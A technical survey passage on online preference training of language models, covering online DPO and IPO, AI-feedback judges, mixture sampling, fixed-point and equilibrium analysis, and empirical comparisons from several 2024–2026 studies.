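Human judges are the natural choice for comparing responses, but they are also the least practical. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that the model's behaviour changed visibly only after about 2,000 training steps, which took about 256,000 samples. They instead used a language model that reads both responses and picks one, and called the procedure online AI feedback. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its two scores to reduce position bias.

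The other option is a reward or preference model trained in advance on human comparisons. It takes little compute to run, which matters most when there are many responses to rank. Ranking sixteen responses takes sixteen scores, whereas judging every pair in both orders takes 240 comparisons. A scoring model also always gives a best and a worst response, which a pairwise judge with cyclic preferences may not.

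The weakness of a pre-trained preference model is that it learned from responses written by other models. In their study of online and offline training, Tang, Guo and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data the model was trained on. When Guo and colleagues replaced the language-model judge in online DPO with a conventional reward model, the new version won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the original.

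Another advantage of a language-model judge is that developers can change its criterion by editing the prompt. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human raters scored these responses 3.26 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for the model trained on helpfulness alone and 3.19 for the model before preference training.

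The size of the judge matters a great deal, and fresh samples don't make up for a poor one. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, to summarise posts. With the larger PaLM 2-L as judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons scored by a separate model, Gemini Pro. With another copy of PaLM 2-XS as judge, it won only 36%, although human raters saw almost no difference in that case (3.41 against 3.46).

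### Hard verdicts and probabilities

Many judges can report a probability as well as a winner. Calandriello and colleagues use it to weight the two possible orderings of the pair. If ℓ(y, y') is the loss with y as the winner, each pair contributes

p ℓ(y, y') + (1 − p) ℓ(y', y)

Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of the gap h. For IPO, the weighted loss is therefore

p ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − p) ( h + 1/(2τ) )²

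which is smallest at h = (p − 1/2)/τ. Single win-or-lose labels have the same target on average, so the probabilities simply remove the noise from the labels. For DPO, the weighted loss is smallest where σ(τh) = p.

If the response more likely to be preferred is always labelled the winner, a response preferred 51% of the time wins every time, which changes the preference function and so the game. In the lopsided cycle, the margins of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 would all become 0.5, and the unregularised equilibrium would move from (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) to the uniform mixture.

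Probabilities are only useful if they are calibrated. If the true preference is 0.55 but an overconfident judge reports 0.9, DPO's target gap is log 9 / τ instead of log(0.55/0.45) / τ, about eleven times the correct size.

### Why training ignores the sampling step

In online training, the policy appears twice: it produces the responses, and it sets the probabilities inside the loss. The complete derivative of the average loss would have a term for each. The first,

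E[ ∇ℓ(y, y') ]

changes the probabilities that the loss assigns to the responses already sampled. The second,

E[ ℓ(y, y') ∇ log( π(y) π(y') ) ]

changes which pairs the policy is likely to produce in future. Online DPO and online IPO keep the first term and drop the second. In code, this is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the samples as fixed data. Guo and colleagues apply it to the judge's verdict as well, since that also depends on the samples.

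The stop-gradient on the sampling distribution is needed because the complete derivative would lead to the wrong policy. Suppose there are two responses, a uniform reference, τ = 0.1 and a judge who always prefers the first response. With the stop-gradient, online IPO settles where the first response has probability 0.993, which is the regularised equilibrium. If the average loss is minimised over the sampling as well, that probability falls to about 0.80. When the policy produces the same response twice, the gap is zero and the loss is 1/(4τ²), or 25, whatever probabilities the policy assigns. A pair of different responses can have a loss of zero, so the policy can lower its average loss by producing the second response more often than it does at the equilibrium.

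With the stop-gradient, identical pairs contribute nothing to the update, and they become more common as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.

### Responses from somewhere else

Some samples can come from sources other than the current policy. *RLHF Workflow* adds each round's pairs to a growing historical dataset, so the newest pairs are a shrinking share of the total. In the iterative experiments of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), the policy writes one new response, and a ranking model compares it with the winner and the loser already in the dataset. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) takes one response from the previous round's policy and the other from a policy that seeks out uncertain comparisons. Using older data takes less compute and can make training steadier, but it moves the opponent away from the current policy.

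IPO-MD, from Calandriello and colleagues, blends the policy with the reference instead. Both responses come from the geometric mixture

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) π_ref(y)^m

where m is the weight of the reference policy. At m = 0 this is online IPO, and at m = 1 every sample comes from the reference. Nash-MD samples its opponent from the same mixture.

This distribution is impractical to sample from. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it needs the probability of the next token given the text so far. For the mixture, that probability depends on every possible continuation, because the "∝" stands for division by a sum over complete texts. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the two models one token at a time. At each step, they take (1 − m) times the policy's log-probability for each token plus m times the reference's, rescale so the probabilities sum to 1, and sample.

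The result is a different distribution, as a two-token example shows. Under both models, the first token is equally likely to be a or b. After a, both models give c and d equal probability. After b, the policy chooses c 90% of the time and the reference chooses d 90% of the time. With m = 1/2, each text's weight is the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two models.

| Text | Policy | Reference | Exact mixture | Token by token |
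|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| a d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| b c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| b d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The exact mixture starts with b only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the models' predictions differ. The token-by-token version starts with b half the time, because it chooses the opening without accounting for those later differences. Such gaps between the two versions can accumulate over hundreds of tokens. Guarantees that assume exact sampling may not hold for the approximation.

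*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) proposes a closer approximation to the exact mixture. It uses GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce texts with probability proportional to a given weight. This requires training an extra model, whose target changes whenever the policy does.

### Every batch or a few large rounds

Fully online training samples from the latest policy at every step. Calandriello and colleagues train for 30,000 steps with 32 prompts per step and two responses per prompt, or 1.92 million generations. Their policy has only 770 million parameters, and at their reported speed of 20,000 steps a day, the run takes about 36 hours on sixteen of Google's TPU chips. *RLHF Workflow* instead samples in three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and sixteen responses per prompt.

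| | Calandriello and colleagues | *RLHF Workflow* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn | 960,000 | 60,000 |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 16 |
| Responses generated | 1,920,000 | 960,000 |
| New pairs for training | 960,000 | 60,000 |
| Policies sampled from | 30,000 | 3 |

The round-based scheme generates half as many responses but gets only a sixteenth as many pairs from them, so it needs eight times as many responses per pair. Its advantage is mostly that the weights stay fixed during generation, so any number of machines can write responses in parallel without waiting for an update. How many verdicts it saves depends on the judge. Scoring each response once with a reward model takes 960,000 scores in total, whereas comparing all sixteen responses to each prompt with each other in both orders would take 14.4 million judgments.

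When training runs in rounds, developers also have to choose whether to keep the reference policy fixed or update it. With a fixed reference, the penalty stays tied to the starting model, and the equation for the regularised equilibrium applies as written. Some developers replace the reference with the latest policy each round, as Jia does. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, which affects whether training settles.

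The model that generates the responses can be refreshed at any interval from one update to a whole round. Lanchantin and colleagues varied this interval, s, measured in updates. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training never refreshes the model. The table shows accuracy on Math500 for the maths runs and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge, for separate chat runs.

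| DPO training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| Offline | 53.7 | 38.3 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | not run | 60.7 |
| Online (every update) | 58.7 | 60.1 |

The differences among the online and semi-online rows are within the noise. On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates went through the same responses about three times, which may be why that setting failed there. Offline training was clearly worse in both tasks.

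### Are fresh samples worth the cost?

At the start of 2024, it was an open question whether DPO would benefit from fresh comparisons generated by the current policy. Offline DPO was simple and inexpensive, and many developers had adopted it. Guo and colleagues offered the first strong evidence against relying on it. Human raters comparing summaries preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, with ties making up the rest. For IPO, the figures were 65% and 4%. With Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO began to get worse after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

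The offline runs in these comparisons learned from human labels and the online runs from a large language model's labels, so the online advantage could have come from the judge rather than from fresh sampling. The poor results with PaLM 2-XS as judge suggest that some of it did.

Later that year, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a cleaner test in which the online and offline runs started from the same information. They trained a large preference model to stand in for human judgment and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline runs trained IPO directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then trained IPO on fresh samples labelled by that smaller model. The large model scored the final policies.

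Online and offline training are hard to compare fairly, because a policy that moves further from its starting point has more opportunity both to improve and to go wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model. Both versions first improved and then deteriorated as the divergence grew, which is over-optimisation. At equal divergence, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, by a large margin for summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, since the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, whereas the online runs used a single configuration. The comparison did not account for the extra computation that online training needs.

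They then tested whether the gap arose because online training uses more varied responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on the collection in shuffled order, which helped little on any of the four datasets except Chat Arena. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, since each update uses the same data, so on the other three datasets the order of the data explained the gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that refreshing every few updates is enough.

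Better data did not close the gap either, since offline training on pairs generated by the strong final policy of an online run improved the starting model only slightly. Data from a policy close to the starting model did help, and training on it resembles the first stage of an online run.

DPO and IPO train a policy to distinguish the preferred response in a pair from the rejected one. The offline policies did this correctly for 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies scored about 50%, which is chance level, yet they wrote better responses. An online policy doesn't train on any fixed set of pairs long enough to classify it well, and it only has to improve on the responses it currently writes.

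### A later explanation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace much of the gap to the penalty. Multiplying the IPO loss by τ and dropping a constant leaves

−h + τh²

The first term pushes the policy towards the winning response, and the second keeps it near the reference. *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that when both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of h² is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the squared term acts as a KL penalty.

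This no longer holds if the responses come from the reference policy and the current policy has moved away from it. The loss then only penalises changes in the probability of texts that the reference policy would generate. Its gradient also contains a term that lowers the probability of both winning and losing responses, and that probability has to go to other texts, which the dataset doesn't cover. Tang and colleagues had seen a symptom of this, a fall in the probability of the dataset's winning responses during training, which was clearest in the offline runs.

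The explanation suggests a cheaper fix. Nguyen and colleagues keep the offline data but multiply each pair's loss by

( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) × ( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

so that pairs the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. This technique, importance sampling, gives the same average as sampling from the current policy, provided that the original data came from the reference and that the two policies can produce the same texts. The trouble is that the weights get out of hand. If each of 500 tokens is just 1% more likely under the current policy, the whole response is 145 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 21,000. Nguyen and colleagues limit the weights, which makes training more stable but means that the average is no longer exact.

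They report less over-optimisation than with ordinary offline training, especially when the penalty is weak. But the method can't provide preference judgments for texts missing from the dataset, so it can substitute for fresh sampling only while the policy stays fairly close to its starting point.

Lanchantin and colleagues' results support the main finding of 2024 on a model with 8 billion parameters, about ten times the size of Tang and colleagues' policies. The results also narrow that finding, since training needs recent samples but not necessarily ones from the latest policy. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model. The reward model in their chat runs favoured long responses, and to counter this they chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted score.

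### Online DPO in released models

Online DPO is also used to train models that people can download. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-weight models from Mistral AI, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Online DPO is the last training stage for both the instruction-following and reasoning versions.

The developers sample two responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. A pairwise reward model takes the conversation and both responses as input and estimates the probability that one response is better than the other. The loss weights the two orderings by this probability, as in Calandriello and colleagues' version. The developers adjust the reward model's temperature to calibrate its estimates. Because the reward model evaluates both responses together, its preferences can be cyclic.

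Fresh sampling helps partly because it catches the model's own mistakes. Small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and a dataset written by other models may contain no examples of this. In Mistral's online runs, a response stuck in a loop automatically loses its comparison. Mistral also let the model run tools while it generated responses, which improved its tool use.

For the reasoning models, online DPO follows reinforcement learning on maths, code and general tasks, and the reward model receives only the final answer, not the reasoning. Online DPO substantially improved the 14B and 8B models on chat benchmarks. The 3B model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so the company released the version trained with online DPO. Mistral says that online training matched human preferences significantly better than offline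 DPO, but gives no figures for that comparison.

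## Where online IPO stops changing

Online IPO has one sensible resting point, the regularised equilibrium of the preference game. Calandriello and colleagues, who introduced the method, derived this result and showed that the method's average update has the same direction as self-play in that game.

### The loss and its fixed point

Online IPO keeps the loss of offline IPO and changes the source of the pairs:

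L(π) = E[ ( h − 1/(2τ) )² ], with y and y' sampled from sg[π]

As before, h is the gap between the winner and the loser, and sg[π] marks the stop-gradient on the sampling step.

To find where the updates stop, suppose for a moment that the responses come from some fixed distribution μ. The loss is then ordinary offline IPO, with its minimum at π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ)/τ ). It is a weighted sum of squares in the log-probabilities, so it is convex in them, and its gradient is zero only at the minimum. Online IPO computes this same gradient with μ equal to the current policy. The gradient therefore vanishes only if the current policy already solves the problem posed by its own samples:

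π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / τ )

This is the equation for the regularised equilibrium, which is unique for any τ > 0.

Calandriello and colleagues call this policy the "minimiser" of the online IPO objective, but "fixed point" is the accurate term, because the data distribution changes with the policy and so there is no single function to minimise. In the earlier example with two responses and a one-sided judge, online IPO settles at 0.993, although the average loss is lowest near 0.80. During training, the loss falls from 25 to about 21 and then rises to 24.7. A developer watching the loss could wrongly conclude from this rise that training had failed, when the policy was in fact approaching the fixed point.

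The argument also assumes that every response has positive probability and that the policy is a table with one adjustable probability per response. A policy that always returned the same response would produce only pairs of identical responses, which have zero gradient, so it would also stop changing without being an equilibrium. A neural network shares its parameters across responses, so the effects of many responses on those parameters can cancel at a policy that is not the equilibrium.

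### Why the update points the same way as self-play

Self-play here means gradient ascent on p(π ≻ sg[π]) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), the policy's payoff against a frozen copy of itself. This leaves out the frozen copy's KL penalty, which is constant and doesn't affect the gradient. To compare the self-play gradient with online IPO's, let d(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and g(y) = ∇_θ log π(y), where θ is the model's parameters.

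Start with one sampled pair. Response y wins with probability p(y ≻ y') and y' wins otherwise. Averaging the loss over the two outcomes and differentiating gives

2 [ d(y) − d(y') − ( p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 )/τ ] × ( g(y) − g(y') )

The symmetry of preferences comes in at the next step. Swap y and y', and the bracket changes sign, because p(y' ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y') makes the preference term flip along with the other two. Both responses come from the same policy, so a pair is equally likely in either order, and the g(y') part contributes exactly as much as the g(y) part. It is enough to keep the g(y) part and double it. Averaging over y' then leaves

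4 Σ_y π(y) g(y) [ d(y) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ( p(y ≻ π) − 1/2 )/τ ]

Finally, the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, which means that Σ_y π(y) g(y) = 0. Any term in the bracket that is the same for every y drops out:

−(4/τ) Σ_y π(y) g(y) [ p(y ≻ π) − τ d(y) ]

The sum is the gradient of the self-play payoff, so a gradient descent step on the online IPO loss has the same direction as a self-play step and is 4/τ times as large. Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/τ because they count only one of the two orderings of each pair. Their code multiplies the loss by τ, which removes τ from this factor and makes runs with different regularisation strengths easier to compare.

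Position bias in the judge breaks this symmetry in individual verdicts. Because the sampled pair arrives in random order, the average update is the same as if the judge had scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The game is therefore still symmetric, although the verdicts are noisier.

Unlike the fixed-point result, this one holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) extends it to single samples. Online IPO is self-play reinforcement learning written as a regression loss, because its gradient on one labelled pair equals that of REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, up to a constant and some clipping, when each response serves as the baseline for the other.

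Using both responses can reduce the variance of the update. Nash-MD-PG, the version of Nash-MD for neural networks, has the same average update as online IPO when its opponent is the current policy, but it adjusts the probability of only one response per comparison. Online IPO in effect averages two such one-sided updates. The variance of the average is half the sum of the variance of one update and the covariance between the two, so it can't exceed that of a one-sided update. It is at most half as large if the two updates are not positively correlated, and Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for that.

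Neither proof shows that the updates reach the fixed point. The direction of each step would be right if the opponent stayed fixed, but the opponent changes too.

### What the penalty does to the answer

Two small examples show how far the fixed point can lie from the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, a difference known as regularisation bias. Both calculations follow directly from the fixed-point equation and are not taken from the literature.

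With two responses, let the better one win 80% of the time, and let the reference be uniform. Whatever the opponent plays, the better response scores 0.3 more than the worse one:

p(1 ≻ μ) − p(2 ≻ μ) = (0.5 − 0.2) μ(1) + (0.8 − 0.5) μ(2) = 0.3

At the fixed point, the log-odds of the better response are 0.3/τ, so its probability is 0.574 at τ = 1 and 0.953 at τ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy would always return the better response. A policy that does this beats the fixed-point policy 62.8% of the time at τ = 1 and 51.4% at τ = 0.1. Online DPO stops at a different point in this example. Offline IPO has the same solution as online IPO because the opponent cancels out. The online and offline targets differ only with three or more responses.

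In the lopsided cycle with a uniform reference, solving the fixed-point equation numerically gives:

| τ | Fixed point of online IPO | Strongest single reply | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.326, 0.366, 0.308) | response 2 | 59.1% |
| 0.1 | (0.418, 0.434, 0.148) | response 2 | 51.7% |
| 0.05 | (0.491, 0.383, 0.125) | response 1 | 51.3% |
| 0.01 | (0.560, 0.306, 0.134) | response 1 | 50.4% |
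| no penalty | (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) | none | 50% |

At τ = 0.1, response 2 is the most likely response, although the unregularised equilibrium plays response 1 twice as often as response 2. Response 1 becomes more likely than response 2 once τ falls below 0.1/log 3, about 0.091, where the fixed point is exactly (3/7, 3/7, 1/7). A strong penalty keeps the policy near the uniform mixture, against which response 2 has the highest average win rate. As the penalty weakens, response 3 becomes rarer, so response 2 gains less from beating it.

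The policy's probabilities are more biased than its win rates. At τ = 0.1 the policy is about 0.15 away from the equilibrium on each of the first two responses, yet the best reply to it wins only 51.7% of the time. The bias matters if a developer cares about the mixture itself, for instance because it is meant to represent a divided population, but it matters little if the policy only needs to be hard to beat.

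*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) argues that the regularised equilibrium loses the property that made the original equilibrium attractive, a win rate of at least 50% against every rival. The table supports this, though the shortfall is small at low τ. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off that makes the bias hard to avoid, because a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but to a point further from the equilibrium of the original game.

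For a language model the bias can be much larger than in a three-response example with a uniform reference. Dividing the fixed-point equation for one response by the equation for another gives the ratio of their probabilities. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, this ratio can differ from the ratio under the reference policy by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). At τ = 1 the factor is 2.7, so if the reference policy writes a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, the equilibrium writes it at most 2.7% of the time, even if judges always prefer it. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which is enough to make that kind of answer dominant. It is still too small to do the same for an answer that the reference policy is e^50 times less likely to write than its usual one, so the regularised equilibrium mostly reweights what the reference policy already does.

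A developer may want this bias. Munos and colleagues introduced the penalty partly because a preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and partly to stay close to a policy already known to be safe. If the preference model is inaccurate, its exact equilibrium is not obviously a better target than a biased one close to the data. I would weigh the bias against the preference model's errors, which the convergence literature mostly leaves out.

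When each round solves IPO exactly, the lopsided cycle oscillates, as Chen and colleagues prove the even cycle does. With τ = 0.1, a policy that starts at (0.428, 0.424, 0.148), one percentage point off the fixed point, is at (0.404, 0.447, 0.148) two rounds later. The error has changed sign and grown by about a third, and the following rounds push the policy further from the fixed point. Online IPO normally takes small gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly, and the theorems that cover such steps have their own conditions, such as a sufficiently strong penalty.

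### IPO-MD: training against a blurred copy

IPO-MD differs from online IPO only in sampling from the mixture π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−m) π_ref(y)^m, so its fixed point follows from the same argument, with μ equal to the mixture:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π_mix) / τ )

At this point the policy is the best reply to a version of itself that has been pulled back towards the reference. It is generally not an equilibrium of the game with strength τ. The mixture, however, is an equilibrium of a different game. Raise both sides to the power 1 − m and multiply by π_ref(y)^m. The left side becomes the mixture, up to rescaling. On the right, the two powers of π_ref combine into one and the exponent shrinks by the factor 1 − m:

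π_mix(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − m) p(y ≻ π_mix) / τ )

This is the equilibrium condition with τ/(1 − m) in place of τ. With m = 0.125, the value Calandriello and colleagues found best, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game whose penalty is about 14% stronger.

However, developers normally deploy the trained policy, which is more extreme than the mixture. In the lopsided cycle with τ = 0.05 and m = 0.5, the effective strength is 0.1, so the mixture is the policy from the table, (0.418, 0.434, 0.148), while the trained policy is (0.454, 0.489, 0.057). Response 1 beats the trained policy 53.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the fixed point of plain online IPO at the same τ. Using the mixture as the opponent may help training settle, but here it makes the deployed policy easier to beat.

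Nash-MD-PG with the same m and τ has the same fixed point as IPO-MD, but the two approach it along different paths. Nash-MD-PG updates on responses sampled from the current policy, while IPO-MD updates on responses sampled from the mixture. The formula that Calandriello and colleagues give for IPO-MD's gradient is missing a term whenever m > 0. It assumes that the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero, which is true when the samples come from the policy itself but generally false when they come from the mixture. The fixed point does not depend on that formula and is correct.

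### The 2024 summarisation tournament

Calandriello and colleagues also compared online IPO with five other online methods on summarising news articles, using a policy with 770 million parameters. The comparison is the original evidence for online IPO, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the model was small and there was only one task. The other methods were online DPO, IPO-MD, Nash-MD-PG, ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) with a learned reward model, and an online version of SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss that falls to zero once the gap is wide enough. A preference model with 3 billion parameters supplied the training labels for every method except RL, whose reward model was the same size. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the final summaries.

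To choose settings for each method, they tried several values of τ, saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, and kept the combination of τ and checkpoint with the best win rate against a fixed RL policy. They then reran each method's best settings with three random seeds. They compared every pair of methods in nine matches, one for each combination of seeds, with 2,000 prompts per match.

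| Rival | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| RL | 79.1% | 77.8% |

The standard deviation across matches was at most 3.8 percentage points, so online IPO and IPO-MD were indistinguishable from each other and clearly ahead of the rest. Calandriello and colleagues conclude that the two are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. The results don't support that, because no policy can beat an equilibrium policy, and five rivals, four of them trained from the same starting checkpoint on the same preference model, are a narrow sample of all policies. The matches do give lower bounds on the losing methods' duality gaps. Online DPO lost 60.8% of its comparisons with online IPO, so under PaLM 2's preferences its gap is at least 0.216. The matches give no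 such lower bound for online IPO, and no upper bound either.

An equilibrium policy doesn't necessarily win by a wide margin. In the even cycle, the uniform mixture ties with every opponent. Against five rivals that always return response 2, it would score 50%, while a policy that always returned response 1 would score 80% and finish first, despite losing 80% of the time to response 3. Choosing checkpoints by their win rate against one fixed RL policy adds to the problem, since it favours good replies to that opponent.

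The chosen settings also raise doubt about whether the runs were near their fixed points. IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG share a fixed point when τ and m are equal, and both did best at m = 0.125, but the best τ was 1.0 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. If both had converged, we would expect the Nash-MD-PG policy to be harder to beat under the training preferences, because its penalty was 125 times smaller. Instead, it lost to IPO-MD 60.8% of the time in the tournament. Perhaps PaLM 2 disagreed with the preference model, the two implementations scaled the penalty differently, or the best checkpoints came from runs that were still far from converging. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the tournament results.

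Its sweep over τ fits the theory better. Online IPO and online DPO performed alike at small τ, but as τ grew, online IPO's win rate against the RL policy fell much faster than online DPO's. The two-response example has the same pattern, because at τ = 1 IPO's target is already close to the reference policy. Runs with a larger τ also took longer to reach their best win rate. This is consistent with the faster convergence that Wang and colleagues describe, because the win rate need not peak at the step where the policy stops changing.

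The methods ranked differently in other experiments. Munos and colleagues found that Nash-MD-PG with m = 0.125 beat pure self-play 59.2% of the time on another summarisation task, whereas IPO-MD gained nothing over online IPO in the tournament. They had used the same settings for all their game-based methods and suggest that this explains some of the difference. Tiapkin and colleagues later trained Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is about five times the size of the tournament's policy, on general prompts, with a larger Gemma model as the final judge. Both online methods beat the starting model about 93% of the time, but online DPO beat online IPO by 52.8% to 47.2%, a small lead but well outside the margin of error.

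## Where online DPO stops changing

Online DPO also has exactly one policy with zero average update among those that give every response some probability. Except in trivial cases, this policy differs from the regularised equilibrium at the same τ, so people often say that online DPO does not find the equilibrium. Most of the difference comes from penalty strength, because the same τ restrains DPO about a quarter as strongly as IPO.

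### The stationarity condition

Let s(y) = τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) be the score that DPO implies for a response, so that the predicted preference for y over y' is σ( s(y) − s(y') ). For a single pair, the slope of the average loss with respect to the gap s(y) − s(y') is

σ( s(y) − s(y') ) − p(y ≻ y')

A gradient step therefore widens the gap when y wins more often than the scores predict and narrows it when y wins less often.

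In online training, both responses come from the current policy. The swapping argument from online IPO works here too and gives the average gradient

−2τ Σ_y π(y) g(y) [ p(y ≻ π) − Σ_y' π(y') σ( s(y) − s(y') ) ]

where g(y) is again the gradient of log π(y). If the policy is a table with one adjustable probability per response, the gradient is zero only when the bracket has the same value for every response. That value has to be zero, because both terms in the bracket average to 1/2 under π. So online DPO stops where

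p(y ≻ π) = Σ_y' π(y') σ( s(y) − s(y') ) for every response y

Calandriello and colleagues derive the same condition in an appendix. Its left side is the response's actual win rate against the policy, and its right side is the win rate that the policy's scores predict. Elo-type chess ratings work similarly, in that a player's rating stops drifting when actual results match expected results. Online IPO has a simpler condition, in which the score itself equals the win rate up to a constant.

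Only the averages have to match. The prediction for an individual pair can be wrong, and in a cycle some of them must be.

The condition has only one solution with every probability positive. This proof, like the other calculations below that name no source, follows from the condition and does not come from the literature. Suppose that π and ρ are both solutions, with scores s and t. Multiply the condition for π by ρ(y) and add up over y, then do the same with the roles exchanged. The two sums are p(ρ ≻ π) and p(π ≻ ρ), which add up to 1. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 as well, this leaves, with each pair of responses counted once,

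Σ_pairs [ ρ(y)π(y') − ρ(y')π(y) ] × [ σ( s(y) − s(y') ) − σ( t(y) − t(y') ) ] = 0

Since s − t = τ log(π/ρ), the two brackets have opposite signs whenever the ratio π/ρ differs between y and y'. No term can therefore be positive, so all the terms are zero, the ratio is the same everywhere, and π equals ρ. A fixed-point argument shows that a solution exists whenever no preference is completely one-sided. As with online IPO, a policy that always returns the same response also stops changing, even though it does not satisfy the condition for the other responses.

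### When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model

If p(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), the standard solution of reinforcement learning from human feedback, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/τ ), has scores equal to r plus a constant. It then predicts the preference correctly for every pair, so the condition holds whichever responses the policy samples. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this policy is a stationary point of online DPO, and by the uniqueness argument it is the only one that gives every response positive probability. (Their theorem says "offline IPO" where the proof is about offline DPO.) Online and offline DPO therefore have the same target under these preferences, and fresh samples can only change how quickly or reliably training reaches it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves fast convergence for on-policy DPO in this setting.

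The result also needs a sufficiently flexible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states that the DPO optimum matches the reward-based policy when policies are tabular. A neural network may not be able to represent the reward-based policy, even when the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. It must then compromise between responses, and the sampling distribution affects which compromise it reaches.

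### Two responses at the same τ

Any two-response problem fits the Bradley-Terry model, because one gap can reproduce one preference. In the earlier case, the better response wins 80% of the time and the reference is uniform. Online DPO stops when the predicted preference is also 0.8, so τ times the log-odds of the better response equals logit(0.8) = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Online IPO stops when the same quantity equals 0.3, the difference between the two win rates.

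| τ | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.953 |

The two would agree at the same τ only if logit(p) = p − 1/2, or equivalently p = σ(p − 1/2). The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the only solution is p = 1/2. Calandriello and colleagues prove this two-response result and describe the condition for agreement as hard to satisfy in general. They also note that the uniform policy satisfies this condition in the even cycle with a uniform reference.

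In general, online DPO and online IPO stop at the same place at the same τ only when the reference policy is already the equilibrium. To see why, suppose online DPO stops at the regularised equilibrium, where score gaps equal differences in win rate. Let w be the highest win rate of any response against the policy. The gaps between that response and the others are all zero or more, and for such gaps σ exceeds 1/2 by at most a quarter of the gap. The average gap is w − 1/2, because the policy wins half the time against itself. Online DPO's condition therefore requires w − 1/2 to be at most a quarter of itself, so w = 1/2. Every response then wins exactly half the time, and the equilibrium is the reference policy.

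This doesn't take online DPO far from the equilibria of the regularised game, though. With two responses, it always stops at one of them, but for a smaller τ. The factor by which τ shrinks is logit(p)/(p − 1/2):

| Better response wins | Online DPO at τ matches online IPO at |
|---|---|
| 60% | τ/4.05 |
| 70% | τ/4.24 |
| 80% | τ/4.62 |
| 90% | τ/5.49 |
| 99% | τ/9.38 |

For close contests the factor is about 4. It grows without limit as the preference becomes one-sided.

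### Why the source of the pairs matters

Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For the "only if" part, suppose the optimum never changes, and let the sampling distribution concentrate on two responses, i and j. The optimality condition then forces σ( s(i) − s(j) ) to equal p(i ≻ j). Since the scores are the same for every sampling distribution, this equality must hold for every pair, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

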